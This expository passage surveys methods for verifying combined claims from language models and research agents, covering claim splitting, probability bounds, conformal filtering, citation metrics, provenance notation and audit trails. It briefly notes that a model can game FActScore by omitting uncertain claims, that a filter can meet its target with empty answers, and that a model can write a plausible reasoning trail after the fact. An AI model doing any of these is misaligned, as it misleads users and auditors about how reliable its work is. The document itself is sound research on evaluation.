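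CLATTER improved the checking of ordinary claims. Eliav and colleagues tested it on 1,500 model-written claims, half of which the documents didn't fully support. It raised average accuracy by 3.8 percentage points across four models trained to reason in writing. The best of them, OpenAI's o4-mini, still misjudged between 13% and 20% of claims, depending on the dataset.

### When splitting helps

Splitting claims into parts doesn't seem to explain CLATTER's improvement by itself. In a smaller test on 100 claims from each of three datasets, Eliav and colleagues added the instructions one at a time. Across eight models, average accuracy was 74.1% without them and 73.3% when the models only had to split the claim and judge each part. It rose to 75.0% when they also had to distinguish a contradiction from a lack of evidence, and to 76.4% when they had to identify the relevant phrase in the document.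 Differences this small could partly be due to chance, but the gain seems to come from making the models look closely at the document.

Tang and colleagues also found no consistent benefit. They split each claim into atomic claims, usually two to four, and accepted it only if the document supported all of them. GPT-4's score rose by 0.3 points, and the changes for seven specialized models ranged from a drop of 3.3 points to a rise of 1.2. Their own best model's score fell by 1.4 points. Splitting also made checking two to four times as expensive.

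This result contradicts earlier work that found splitting necessary. The difference may depend on the checker, since Tang and colleagues trained their models to consider every fact in a sentence. A weaker checker might overlook part of a long claim unless someone splits the claim first. But splitting also creates more chances for error, because one wrong verdict on one part is enough to reject a claim whose parts all have support.

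Splitting can also show where a mistake is, even when it doesn't improve the verdict. Tang and colleagues discuss a summary of an interview about airlines, which states that experts disagree with airlines' claims that weather and labour problems are beyond their control. In the interview, the expert accepts the excuse about weather but not the one about labour. A verdict on the whole sentence would show only that something is wrong, while separate verdicts would show that the error is in the statement about weather.

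Splitting can also help a checker find evidence, since a search for Agnes Pell by name is more likely to find her obituary. Tang and colleagues note that splitting may still be necessary to find documents, even if it isn't necessary to compare a claim with them.

These results suggest that a checker should split a combined claim when searching for evidence, then judge the whole claim against all the evidence. GPT-4o mini's better score on whole summaries in MontageLie is consistent with this. But MontageLie and the datasets behind MiniCheck and CLATTER don't require evidence from several documents, so the approach still needs testing on combined claims.

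### What the list of claims leaves out

Some texts mislead only by omission, and contain no false statement or false link for a checker to find. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England. It says that she was queen and that her father's annulment of his marriage led to her exclusion from the succession, but not how she regained her place. FActScore measures only the claims that a text makes, so leaving out something important doesn't lower the score. A model can even raise its score by leaving out the claims it is least sure of.

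Omissions matter more when a text aggregates evidence. Suppose a report quotes three mill owners who complained about Kestrel's looms and leaves out 37 who praised them. Every quotation is accurate, so a claim-by-claim check would find nothing wrong. AVeriTeC, a 2023 collection of real-world claims with evidence from the web, has a label for conflicting evidence and cherry-picking. To apply it, a checker has to look for evidence the text didn't mention. SmoothScore looks for evidence against each conclusion, but only in the documents a report cites.

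The report might also state that most mill owners disliked the looms. This is an atomic claim too, but a checker that fetches only the three most relevant letters might find the three complaints and accept the claim.

Finally, a false claim may have no evidence against it. Perplexity wrote that the actress Julia Faye had appeared in *Cleopatra* (1934). No sentence in Wikipedia contradicts this, but neither the article on Faye nor the one on the film mentions the other. Annotators rejected the claim because they expected at least one of the articles to mention it. Min and colleagues examined 30 of the claims that annotators had rejected in Perplexity's texts and found that seven were of this kind.

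Judging a claim by what the sources leave out works only where they are fairly complete. Max Glockner and colleagues argued in 2022 that fact-checking software is unrealistic if it depends on finding counter-evidence, because for some false claims none exists. Combined claims are especially likely to lack counter-evidence, because they may be about something nobody has written about. If a model infers from the diary and the timetable that Agnes Pell reached London at 7.15, and nobody recorded the train's delay, a checker will find support for both parts and nothing against the conclusion.

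## How doubt about the parts carries over to the conclusion

A checker can rarely be certain of a claim. Suppose she is 95% sure that Agnes Pell founded Kestrel Looms and 95% sure that Pell came from Dundee. She should be less sure that the firm's founder came from Dundee, because either premise could be wrong, but probability theory limits how far her confidence should drop.

### Adding up the doubts

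The uncertainty of a statement is 1 minus its probability, so a claim that is 95% probable has an uncertainty of 5%. The philosopher Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, proved that if a conclusion follows logically from its premises, its uncertainty can't exceed the sum of theirs. Ernest Adams later built a system of logic on this result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives it in a form equivalent to this:

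U(conclusion) ≤ U(premise 1) + U(premise 2) + … + U(premise n)

A validly drawn conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the chance of that is at most the sum of each premise's chance of being false. For the Kestrel reply, that sum is 10%, so the conclusion is at least 90% probable.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of premises grows. In the table, each premise is 95% probable. Premises are independent if the truth of some has no bearing on the truth of the others.

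| Premises | Lowest possible probability of the conclusion | Probability that all premises are true, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 75% | 77% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% |
| 20 | 0% | 36% |

Suppes thought this explained why people distrust elaborate arguments about politics or personal motives, even when the logic seems sound.

An argument is most likely to have a false premise when no two of its premises are ever false together. If each of five premises has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is then 25%. The chance is lower if their errors overlap. For example, if all five premises come from one trade register, and the only risk is a 5% chance that the register is a forgery, there is a 95% chance that all five are true.

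The conclusion can also be more probable than all the premises being true together, because it may be true even if a premise is false. For example, if someone other than Pell founded Kestrel but also came from Dundee, the reply is still right. The 77% in the table is the chance that five independent premises are all true, so the conclusion may be more probable than that.

Finally, some premises may not be needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an argument with premises p, q, r and s and the conclusion "p, and either q or r". The premises' uncertainties are 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11, so the upper limit on the conclusion's uncertainty is their sum, 9/11. But the conclusion doesn't depend on s, and leaving it out reduces the limit to 5/11. A refined version of the rule also counts q and r at half weight, since the conclusion needs only one of them, which lowers the limit to 3/11.

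The rule covers only conclusions that follow logically from the listed premises. The claim that Pell reached London at 7.15 doesn't follow from them, because it also depends on the train running on time. Here Suppes gives a second rule, which multiplies probabilities. If there is a 90% chance that the diary and timetable are both right, and in that case a 95% chance that the train arrived on time with Pell on board, then the claim is at least 85.5% probable.

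### Accepting each claim but not all of them

People often accept a claim once it seems probable enough. The philosopher Henry Kyburg showed in 1961 that this leads to what is now called the lottery paradox. According to *A Review of the Lottery Paradox* (2007), his example was a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, in which anything more than 99% probable counts as very likely. Ticket 1 has a 99.9% chance of losing, so it seems reasonable to accept that it will lose. The same is true of every other ticket. But if we accept all 1,000 statements together, we have to accept that no ticket will win, which we know is false.

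The lottery is a worst case for the rule about uncertainty. Each statement has an uncertainty of 0.1%, and the uncertainties of all 1,000 statements add up to 100%. Because exactly one ticket wins, no two statements can be false together, and the combined statement is certain to be false.

David Makinson published the preface paradox in 1965. In *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes* (2012), he recalls noticing the problem in a textbook when he was a graduate student. The textbook's author presumably believed every statement in the book, but acknowledged in the preface that errors must remain. These beliefs can't all be true, yet the author seems reasonable.

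The reader of a long report by a deep research agent is in the same position. If the report makes 200 claims, each 99% likely to be true, and their errors are independent, the reader can reasonably rely on any one claim. But the report probably contains about two errors, and there is only a 13% chance that it contains none.

Kyburg replied that accepting each part doesn't commit us to accepting the whole. We can accept that each ticket will lose without accepting that they all will. He jokingly called the insistence on always joining accepted statements "conjunctivitis".

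Others keep the step but argue that a high probability is not enough to justify a belief, and that we should reserve judgement on every ticket until the draw. Kyburg objected that this would leave us with almost no beliefs about the world. It would also leave a checker with very little to accept, since almost any document could contain a mistake.

Makinson suggests a middle way that seems more useful for checking. He compares joining statements to compressing a digital image, which loses a little quality each time. The loss is acceptable if the image starts out sharp and we don't compress it too often. If two premises are each 99% probable, a conclusion that follows from them is at least 98% probable. A checker can therefore safely join two such premises, but not 200 claims, even if each was checked to the same standard.

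### When a second source helps

So far, combining claims has only added doubt, because the conclusion needed every premise. But two sources that support the same claim can reduce doubt about it.

Suppose a checker thinks there is a 50% chance that Agnes Pell came from Dundee, and then finds an obituary that says Pell did. If the obituary is four times as likely to say this when it is true as when it is false, the odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. A school record that independently supports Dundee just as strongly raises the odds to 16:1, or about 94%.

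Suppes illustrates the same calculation with an urn of black and white balls. Under hypothesis H, the share of white balls is r, and under the alternative it is s. Before any draw, H has a probability of p. After two white draws, with the first ball put back before the second, its probability is:

P(H) = r²p ÷ (r²p + s²(1 − p))

With r = 0.8, s = 0.2 and p = 0.5, this is 0.32 ÷ 0.34, or about 94%.

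Now suppose that the second source is a magazine profile whose writer copied Pell's birthplace from the obituary. The writer would have written "Dundee" whether or not the obituary was right, so the profile adds no evidence and the probability stays at 80%. If there is an even chance that the writer copied the obituary instead of checking independently, the two sources together give odds of 6:1 that Pell was born in Dundee, or a probability of about 86%.

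Sources can also share a mistake without copying each other. If the obituary writer and the magazine writer both interviewed the same mistaken cousin, their agreement is weak evidence. The false documents that Zhu and colleagues planted had a single origin, so five of them were no better evidence than one. To tell how much an extra source adds, a checker needs to know where its information came from, which many documents leave out.

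A combined claim can involve both effects. If there is a 95% chance that Pell was the founder and only the obituary supports her birthplace, the Kestrel reply has at least a 75% chance of being correct. Adding the school record raises that minimum to 89%.

### Removing claims until the answer is reliable enough

These calculations need a probability for each claim, which a checker may not have. Conformal factuality avoids this by measuring how often whole answers are free of errors. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced the method, which removes doubtful claims from an answer until the rest meets a chosen standard. It works as follows:

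1. Split each answer in a calibration set (a sample of answers used to set the standard) into claims, and have people label each one true or false.
2. Give each claim a score, such as the number of times it appears in five other answers by the same model to the same question.
3. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off at which every remaining claim is true.
4. Choose a cut-off high enough for most of the calibration answers.
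5. Remove every claim below this cut-off from new answers.

Suppose there are 49 calibration answers and the user wants at least 90% of filtered answers to contain no false claims. The program sorts the 49 cut-offs and chooses the 45th lowest. If a new question comes from the same mix as the calibration questions, the cut-off needed for its answer is equally likely to fall in any of the 50 positions among the 49. The chosen cut-off is therefore high enough in 45 cases out of 50, or 90%.

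This guarantee is stricter than a FActScore of 90%, because it requires every claim in an answer to be true, while FActScore measures the share of claims that are true. It also accounts for errors that tend to occur together, because people check every claim in the calibration answers.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method with GPT-4 on 50 questions from each of three datasets. For biographies, it raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 25% to 80%, but removed about half of the claims. For mathematics problems, it raised the share by about 15 percentage points and removed only about 10% of the claims.

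The scores affect how much of an answer the program keeps. A model that has learned the wrong birthplace for Pell may repeat it in all five extra answers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The guarantee can still hold, because such errors in the calibration set raise the cut-off, but the program then removes more true claims too.

The guarantee is also only an average. If three-quarters of users ask about famous people and always get error-free answers, while the rest ask about obscure people and get error-free answers 60% of the time, the overall rate is still 90%. Someone who asks about Agnes Pell may well be in the second group.

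Mohri and Hashimoto also assume that an answer is correct if each of its remaining claims is. The biography that merged two men called Dick Hanley would violate this assumption.

### Keeping the steps that other steps need

Removing claims one at a time can also damage an argument. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about points on a straight line. A model calculated the line's slope in two ways, as −3/2 and as −9/(p − 2), then set the two equal and found that p is 8. It later made a mistake with another unknown, q. The original method removed the mistake but also the step that introduced −9/(p − 2). The next step, which used that expression, stayed in the answer with nothing to show where the expression came from.

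Rubin-Toles and colleagues require "coherent factuality", which means that each claim has to follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the claims before it. GPT-4o draws a graph showing which claims depend on which, and their method keeps a claim only if it also keeps everything that claim depends on. It chooses the cut-off for keeping claims by checking whether these connected sets are correct, instead of checking each claim separately.

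On competition mathematics problems, about 90% of the filtered answers met this stricter standard, and the program kept close to 80% of the claims. The filtered answers were also a more useful starting point for GPT-4, which originally made errors on 28% of the problems. With the target error rate set at 5%, its error rate fell to 10% when it completed answers from the new filter, but only to 26% with the original one. At a target of 10%, its error rate was 11% with the new filter and 17% with the original.

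This approach suits combined claims in principle. If the program removed "Agnes Pell founded Kestrel Looms", it would also remove the conclusion about Dundee. But GPT-4o had trouble drawing graphs for long answers. Its graphs for biographies made no sense, and some contained loops in which claims depended on each other. Reports that mix separate facts with arguments might cause similar problems.

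*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) argues that filtering in general often leaves answers incomplete, and that a model asked to fill the gaps may add new false claims. It proposes calibrating how the model generates its answers instead of removing claims afterwards.

### Whether the guarantee survives real use

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, tested the original method on models that answer from documents. They used biographies, mathematics problems and questions people had typed into Google, and gave the model a reference text with each question.

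When they calibrated on answers by GPT-4 but tested on answers by a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the share of error-free answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. Even a change in a model's settings may matter. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models, varying how randomly the models chose words and how precisely their weights were stored. Tests that kept the calibration settings substantially overstated how reliable the models would be under other settings.

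Next, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the answers with plausible false ones. The share of error-free answers dropped sharply as the proportion rose. This is consistent with the mathematics, which assumes that new answers resemble the calibration answers, but a user can't easily tell when that assumption has failed.

When the researchers also added enough false claims to the calibration answers, the results rose back to the target, but the filter left many more answers empty. The usual measure counts an empty answer as error-free, so a system can meet its target by returning empty answers.

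The labels are another source of doubt, because a small OpenAI model, GPT-5 nano, labeled which claims were true. On a sample of 200 claims, its labels matched each of two graduate students' labels about 77% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 73% of the time. The model was therefore about as consistent as a person, but a guarantee calibrated on its labels covers only what the model would label as true.

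Chen and colleagues also assumed a perfect search, in which the reference text always contained or implied the answer. In ordinary use, a search might miss Pell's obituary. The filter could then remove an unsupported claim about her birthplace, but it couldn't find the missing document.

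## Tracing a combined claim back to its sources

To judge how far to trust the Kestrel reply, a checker needs its provenance, a record of which documents the reply depends on and how it combines them. Most systems that cite sources provide much less, usually a few links after each sentence, and researchers have mainly measured how good those links are.

### Citation recall and precision

Rashkin and colleagues named their test for support Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). The word "Identified" is important. If a model writes that Kestrel's founder came from Dundee without citing a source, some document may well support the statement, but the reader doesn't know which one.

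In 2023, Tianyu Gao and colleagues introduced two measures of citation quality as part of a test called ALCE. Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited passages support. To measure it, a program joins all the passages cited for a statement and uses a language model to check whether the combined text entails the statement. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their statements. A citation fails if its passage doesn't support the statement alone and the other cited passages support the statement without it. Citations attached to an unsupported statement also fail.

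Suppose a model cites the trade register and the obituary for the Kestrel reply. Together they support it, so recall is 100%. Neither supports it alone, but both are needed, so both citations pass and precision is also 100%. If the model adds a citation to a general history of weaving, precision falls to two-thirds.

A checker who reads the sources one at a time, as MiniCheck does, would reject both citations, although there is nothing wrong with them.

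Several tests of deep research agents work this way. In *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a set of research tasks that many later studies use, a language model compares each statement with one cited page and answers "support" or "not support". *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), a test of investment reports, counts a claim as a hallucination if it is not present in the given citations. Taken literally, this rule would count every combined claim as a hallucination, since no single source states the whole claim.

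*CompareDR* (2026) has a better rule. It instructs the judging model that several pieces of evidence may jointly support a claim, but that the model must not fill in missing premises. Documents A and B would pass under this rule. Agnes Pell's diary and the railway timetable would not fully support the claim that she was in London by 7.15, because neither shows that the train ran on time.

The choice of rule can also affect how models behave. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, study judges of citation quality because developers increasingly use these judges to reward models during training. A judge that reads sources one at a time could train a model to avoid combined claims, or to cite any page that states the conclusion outright, even a poor one.

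### Writing down how sources combine

Even a list of citations with perfect recall and precision doesn't show which sources support a claim alone and which support it only in combination. Suppose the checker finds document C, a local history that mentions "Kestrel's Dundee-born founder". Now either A and B together or C alone would support the reply.

Database researchers have a compact notation for this, which Todd Green, Grigoris Karvounarakis and Val Tannen introduced in *Provenance Semirings* (2007). They give each record in a database its own letter. When a result needs two records together, they multiply the letters, and when a result can be reached in two ways, they add them. The provenance of the Kestrel reply is therefore:

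ab + c

To test whether a claim still has support if one source is worthless, the checker replaces that source's letter with 0. Any term multiplied by that letter becomes 0, and if the whole expression comes to 0, the remaining sources don't support the claim.

| Sources withdrawn | What remains | Is the reply still supported? |
|---|---|---|
| A | c | Yes |
| B | c | Yes |
| C | ab | Yes |
| A and B | c | Yes |
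| A and C | 0 | No |
| B and C | 0 | No |

The flat list "A, B, C" loses this information. It fits ab + c, but also a + b + c, where each source is enough alone, and abc, where the claim needs all three. If A and C turn out to be forgeries, a reader with only the list might think the obituary still supports the claim, but the obituary doesn't mention Kestrel.

ALCE's precision measure can even penalize a model for citing both routes. If the model cites all three documents, A fails because A alone doesn't support the reply, and B and C still support it without A. B fails for the same reason. Precision is one-third, and citing only C would raise it to 100%. But the reader would lose the second route, which she would need if the local history were wrong.

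The notation also helps with the probabilities in the previous section. If A and B are each 95% likely to be right, C is 80% likely to be right, and their errors are independent, there is about a 98% chance that at least one route is sound. But if the local historian got his information from the register and the obituary, c stands for ab, and the expression becomes ab + ab. The second route then adds no new evidence, and both routes fail if either A or B is wrong.

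A database query joins records by exact rules, but someone reading documents A and B has to decide that both refer to the same Agnes Pell. Adding that judgement as d changes the expression to abd + c. In the biography that merged two men called Dick Hanley, every source was accurate, and the only error was in d, the judgement that they all described the same man.

Other combined claims are hard to express in this notation. Multiplying and adding can show how sources support a claim, but not how a new source undermines one, as the newspaper report of snow on the line did. Claims that aggregate many sources can also have too many possible routes to write out. If all forty mill owners complained about the looms, any 21 of their letters would establish that most of them did, and there are about 131 billion ways to choose 21 letters from 40. A useful record would instead list all the letters,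 show how the model classified each one, and give the count.

### Which sources the model used

A provenance expression describes which sources support a claim, but not which ones led the model to make it. The post-rationalized citations that Wallat and colleagues describe support a statement that the model got from somewhere else. A model can also use a page without citing it. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* covers about 14,000 real conversations with models that can search the web, and reports that Perplexity's Sonar visited roughly ten relevant pages per query but cited only three or four. Some of the uncited pages may have had no effect on the answer, so this gap is only a rough estimate of how many pages the model used without citing.

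Removing one source at a time and asking again can fail to show which sources a claim depends on. If the claim's support is ab + c, meaning that it follows either from A and B together or from C alone, then removing any one source still leaves enough to support it. A model that reasoned perfectly from the documents would give the same answer each time, and a tester would wrongly conclude that none of the sources mattered.

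*ContextCite* avoids this by removing many random combinations of sources. After each removal, it measures how likely the model is to give its original response. It then fits a linear model that weights each source by how much its presence raises that likelihood on average.

As a simplified case, suppose each source has an even chance of being present, and the model answers "Dundee" exactly when the remaining documents support it. The model always gives this answer when C is present. Without C, it does so only when both A and B are present, which happens a quarter of the time. C's weight is the difference between those rates, 0.75, and the same calculation gives A and B 0.25 each. All three sources now have a positive weight, but A and B look like weak evidence when each is half of a complete argument.

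Weights alone also can't show whether the model needs two sources together or could rely on either one. If A and B are the only sources, each gets a weight of 0.5 in both cases. To tell the cases apart, a tester has to try particular combinations, for example by checking whether the model still answers "Dundee" when only B is left.

Unlike a comparison of texts, this method can show what influenced the model. If removing the obituary makes no difference in any combination of sources, Pell's birthplace probably came from the model's weights. The method does not establish whether the claim has support.

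### Tracing claims to training data

Finding where a claim came from is harder when the facts are in the model's weights. Researchers can't retrain a large model once for every document, leaving that document out each time, so they use influence functions to estimate the result. These calculate how slightly changing one training document's importance would alter the model and, in turn, the probability of a given output.

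In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that a document's influence fell almost to zero when it mentioned the key phrases in the opposite order from the test text. So a document that says "Agnes Pell founded Kestrel Looms" might have little influence on a reply that names the firm before the founder, even though the document states the right fact.

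Influence functions could in principle identify both the document about the founder and the one about her birthplace, although neither states the conclusion. But they score each document separately, so the scores, like *ContextCite*'s weights, don't show whether the model needed two documents together. When hundreds of documents repeat a fact, each may have a tiny score, because the model would have learned the fact without any one of them. The freight records that reveal the location of Site 9 would pose the same problem.

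OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes a simpler approach. It searches the trillions of tokens used to train the institute's OLMo models for passages that match part of an output word for word, and shows the matching documents within seconds. This is very useful for finding a memorized sentence or a copied mistake, but much less useful for a combined claim. The full claim may not appear in any document, and a phrase from it, such as "came from Dundee", may match a page about something unrelated.

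A combined claim is easier to trace when the model writes out its steps. If the model writes "The founder of Kestrel Looms was Agnes Pell" before giving its answer, OLMoTrace might find that sentence in the training data and a separate one about Pell's birthplace. The checker would have evidence for both facts, though a matching passage doesn't prove that the model learned the fact from it. Both methods also need the training data, which the companies behind the best-known models don't publish.

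### Links that lead nowhere

Most users have to rely on the links in an answer, and some of those links are invented. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links that ten models and agents, most of them from 2025, gave in answers to 100 research questions. It counted a link as hallucinated if the link didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, had never saved a copy. By this measure, each system hallucinated between 3% and 13% of its links.

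The rate of invented links was 10.7% for the two deep research agents together and 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary web search. The first figure mostly reflects Gemini 2.5 Pro's agent, which produced nearly three-quarters of the agents' links and invented 13.3% of the links it gave. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5%. Rao and colleagues describe their estimates as lower bounds, but real pages that the archive never saved would inflate the estimates.

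Invented links are a bigger problem for combined claims than for claims that rely on one source. If 10.7% of links are invented and the errors are independent, a claim that needs two sources has a 20% chance of including at least one invented link, and a claim that needs four has a 36% chance.

This problem is fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program for testing links and let them correct their answers. The share of links confirmed as broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to below 1% for the other two. The program can show only that a page exists, and it couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because websites block automated visitors.

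### Pages that don't support the claim

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked whether each citation's link works, whether the page is on the right topic, and whether it supports the facts in the sentence. They tested 14 models, using a language model to judge relevance and factual support. Among the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported the facts for only 39% to 77% of citations. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, and GPT-5 Mini did worst.

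They also varied how many times two of the models could use their search tools. The table shows the share of citations that passed the fact check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model given more material confuses which information came from which page. That is plausible, but the decline could also come from their scoring method. They score each sentence against one page at a time. An agent that has read more pages may write more sentences that draw on several of them, and these would fail even if the citations were complete. Their program also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, some of which the agent may not have meant it to cover. Scoring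 each sentence against all its cited pages together would show how much of the decline remains.

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a more detailed method on 303 questions, some from a website about public debates and others from experts. For each answer, they made two grids with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid records which sources each statement cites, and the other records which sources support it. Comparing them shows which citations don't support their statements and which supporting sources the answer should have cited.

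The results are from August 2025. A statement is "unsupported" if none of the sources listed with the answer support it, including sources the statement doesn't cite.

| Agent | Accurate citations | Unsupported relevant statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
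| Gemini Deep Research | 50.3% | 53.6% |

Some of these figures may be unreliable. The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, not 50.3%. Perplexity's two figures are also hard to reconcile. A citation is accurate if its source supports the statement, so both figures could be right only if most of the accurate citations were on statements that the judge considered irrelevant to the question. On a sample of 100 checks, the judge's decisions correlated only moderately with people's (0.62).

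The grid also can't record that sources support a claim only when taken together. In the row for the Kestrel reply, the boxes for A and B would both be empty, so the reply would count as unsupported. Most of the failures in the table probably don't come from combined claims, but nobody has counted how many do.

A report with a poor citation score isn't necessarily wrong. In *DREAM* (2026), an open-source agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.78 for citation integrity, mainly because it rarely linked claims to particular sources. But it scored 58.15 for factuality, the highest of the three agents in the comparison.

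Results may also vary with the questions. *DRACO* (2026), by researchers at Perplexity, uses tasks based on anonymized requests to the company's deep research service, and grades citation quality along with accuracy, completeness and presentation. These tasks should be closer to everyday use than questions written for a test, but Perplexity sells one of the systems people would want to compare.

### Where citations go wrong

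Deep research agents usually consist of several smaller agents. A searcher fetches pages and extracts or summarizes their content, a researcher turns this material into notes with citations, and an orchestrator writes the final report. A citation can get lost at any of these stages.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, developed a way to find the stage responsible. They compare each sentence an agent writes with the material that agent received, instead of with the original web pages. Suppose an orchestrator receives the notes "Agnes Pell founded Kestrel Looms", citing A, and "Agnes Pell came from Dundee", citing B. It then writes the Kestrel reply. The check works as follows:

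1. Find all the passages in the notes that support the reply. If they don't fully support it together, the orchestrator has hallucinated.
2. Set aside any passages without citations. If the rest no longer support the reply, the orchestrator relied on uncited material.
3. See whether the reply has citations of its own. If not, the orchestrator dropped them.
4. Keep only the passages whose citations the reply repeats. If these no longer support it, the citations are insufficient.

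If the orchestrator cites only the obituary, the reply fails at step 4. Combined claims are particularly prone to this error because the model can draw a correct conclusion from two notes and then cite only one. Because the method checks the passages together, it can detect this mistake without rejecting a combined claim that is properly cited.

Hirsch and colleagues tested three leading open-source systems on 20 research tasks. In MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the agents that summarized one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% and 14.9% of sampled sentences, respectively. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the searcher summarized all the documents found for a query at once and made mistakes in 62.0% of sampled sentences. This is some of the most direct evidence that combining sources causes errors. But the systems use different language models, so the number of documents may not explain the whole difference.

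Citation recall for the finished reports was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. The method traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's reports to the orchestrator. Roughly 30% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. The orchestrator's share may be too high, because the method works backward from the finished report and stops at the first agent that made a mistake. If the researcher agent also made an error in the same sentence, the method would not count it.

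Two simple changes seemed to help AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator extracts from individual pages instead of the researcher's notes, and the other told it not to use information without citations. On 50 tasks, each change raised citation recall from 64.5% to just under 70%. The standard errors were between three and four points, so those gains could be partly due to chance. The extracts also raised citation precision from 87.6% to 94.1%, and neither change noticeably affected the quality of the reports.

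### Audit trails for claims

In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) propose that deep research agents keep a record of how they reached each claim. They consider an agent auditable if an independent reviewer can check its claims with far less effort than it took to produce them. Ordinary logs aren't enough for this because they show which pages an agent opened and what code it ran, but not why it thought the results supported its conclusion.

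Their record is a graph with three kinds of node. Source nodes hold an excerpt and its address, reasoning nodes hold an inference, and claim nodes hold statements in the final report. Links show whether one node supports, contradicts, refines or is a prerequisite for another. In the Kestrel example, A and B would both lead to a reasoning node, "the founder and the woman in the obituary are the same Agnes Pell", which would lead to the reply. C would lead to the reply by a separate path, so the graph could preserve everything in ab + c.

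They propose four measures of how good such a record is:

- Provenance coverage is the share of claims with a complete path back to sources.
- Provenance soundness is the share of citations whose source supports the claim.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the agent reports.
- Audit effort is the average time an expert needs to check a claim.

The soundness formula has a familiar flaw because it compares a claim with each cited source separately. The Kestrel reply would therefore score zero for A and B, even with a perfect graph. A better formula would test each reasoning node against everything that leads into it, much as Hirsch and colleagues test each agent against its inputs. The contradiction measure also misses some omissions. An agent could ignore the report of snow at York and still get a full score, because the report contradicts neither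 the diary nor the timetable.

Rasheed and colleagues argue that the graphs would be worth the overhead, because automated checks can run in milliseconds per claim and catching an error early saves expert time, but they don't measure this. An agent would need extra computing time to write down and test each inference, and some checks would require a language model, which is slower than looking up a link in a graph.

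Other studies give a rough idea of how much time and money human checking takes. Hirsch and colleagues' annotators took about ten minutes to judge one sentence against the material an agent had received, at $35 an hour. GPT-5 Deep Research's answers in *DeepTRACE* averaged about 142 statements. At that pace and rate, checking one answer would take one person nearly 24 hours and cost about $830. That covers only the comparison with the material the agent received, so tracing every claim back to the original pages could take longer.

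A record of which sources each claim depends on would save the most time on combined claims. If a report lists 20 sources without this record, a checker looking for sources that together support a claim has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 groups of three to consider. If the record shows that the claim depends on sources A and B, the checker has only that pair to consider.

But the checker also has to trust the record. Software can reliably log which pages an agent opened and what text it passed on, but if the model writes the reasoning nodes, it can produce a convincing path after settling on its answer, just as it can find a citation for an answer it already had. Withdrawing sources can test this. If the trail gives ab as the only route to the Kestrel reply but the agent still answers "Dundee" without the obituary, the trail may not show where the claim came from, even though it may be a sound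 argument for it.

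## Giving assurance for outputs that no source contains

Suppose the archive that holds Kestrel Looms' records wants to let visitors ask a language model questions. Staff can verify a reply by reading the documents behind it, but the archive has to decide whether to open the service before any visitor has asked a question. For that it needs assurance, which is justified confidence that a system's outputs will be good enough for a stated use. A correct reply about Agnes Pell is weak evidence that the next reply will be correct, and even a system that deserves confidence will make some mistakes.

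### What an assurance case contains

Engineers set out the reasons for such confidence in an assurance case, which is called a safety case when it argues that something is safe. British law has required safety cases for offshore oil installations since the early 1990s, following the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people. The operator has to argue that its own installation is safe and provide the evidence.

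A case for the archive's service might contain:

1. A main claim: at most one reply in 100 will contain a false statement.
2. The intended use: visitors asking about the firm's history, with 1,000 documents to draw on.
3. An argument that breaks the main claim into smaller ones, such as that the search finds the right documents, the model reports each one accurately, and it joins them correctly.
4. Evidence for each smaller claim, such as test results.
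5. Assumptions and known weaknesses, such as the assumption that visitors' questions will resemble the test questions.

An assurance case is also a combined claim, with test reports among its sources, and it can go wrong in the same ways. Every test result may be accurate while the main claim goes further than the results justify.

### Why combination makes assurance harder

The argument that combination makes assurance harder has four premises:

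1. Possible combinations far outnumber sources, so nobody can test them all.
2. A model that passes tests on single facts may still join facts badly.
3. A new conclusion has no reference answer to compare it with.
4. Checking a conclusion may take expertise in every field it draws on.

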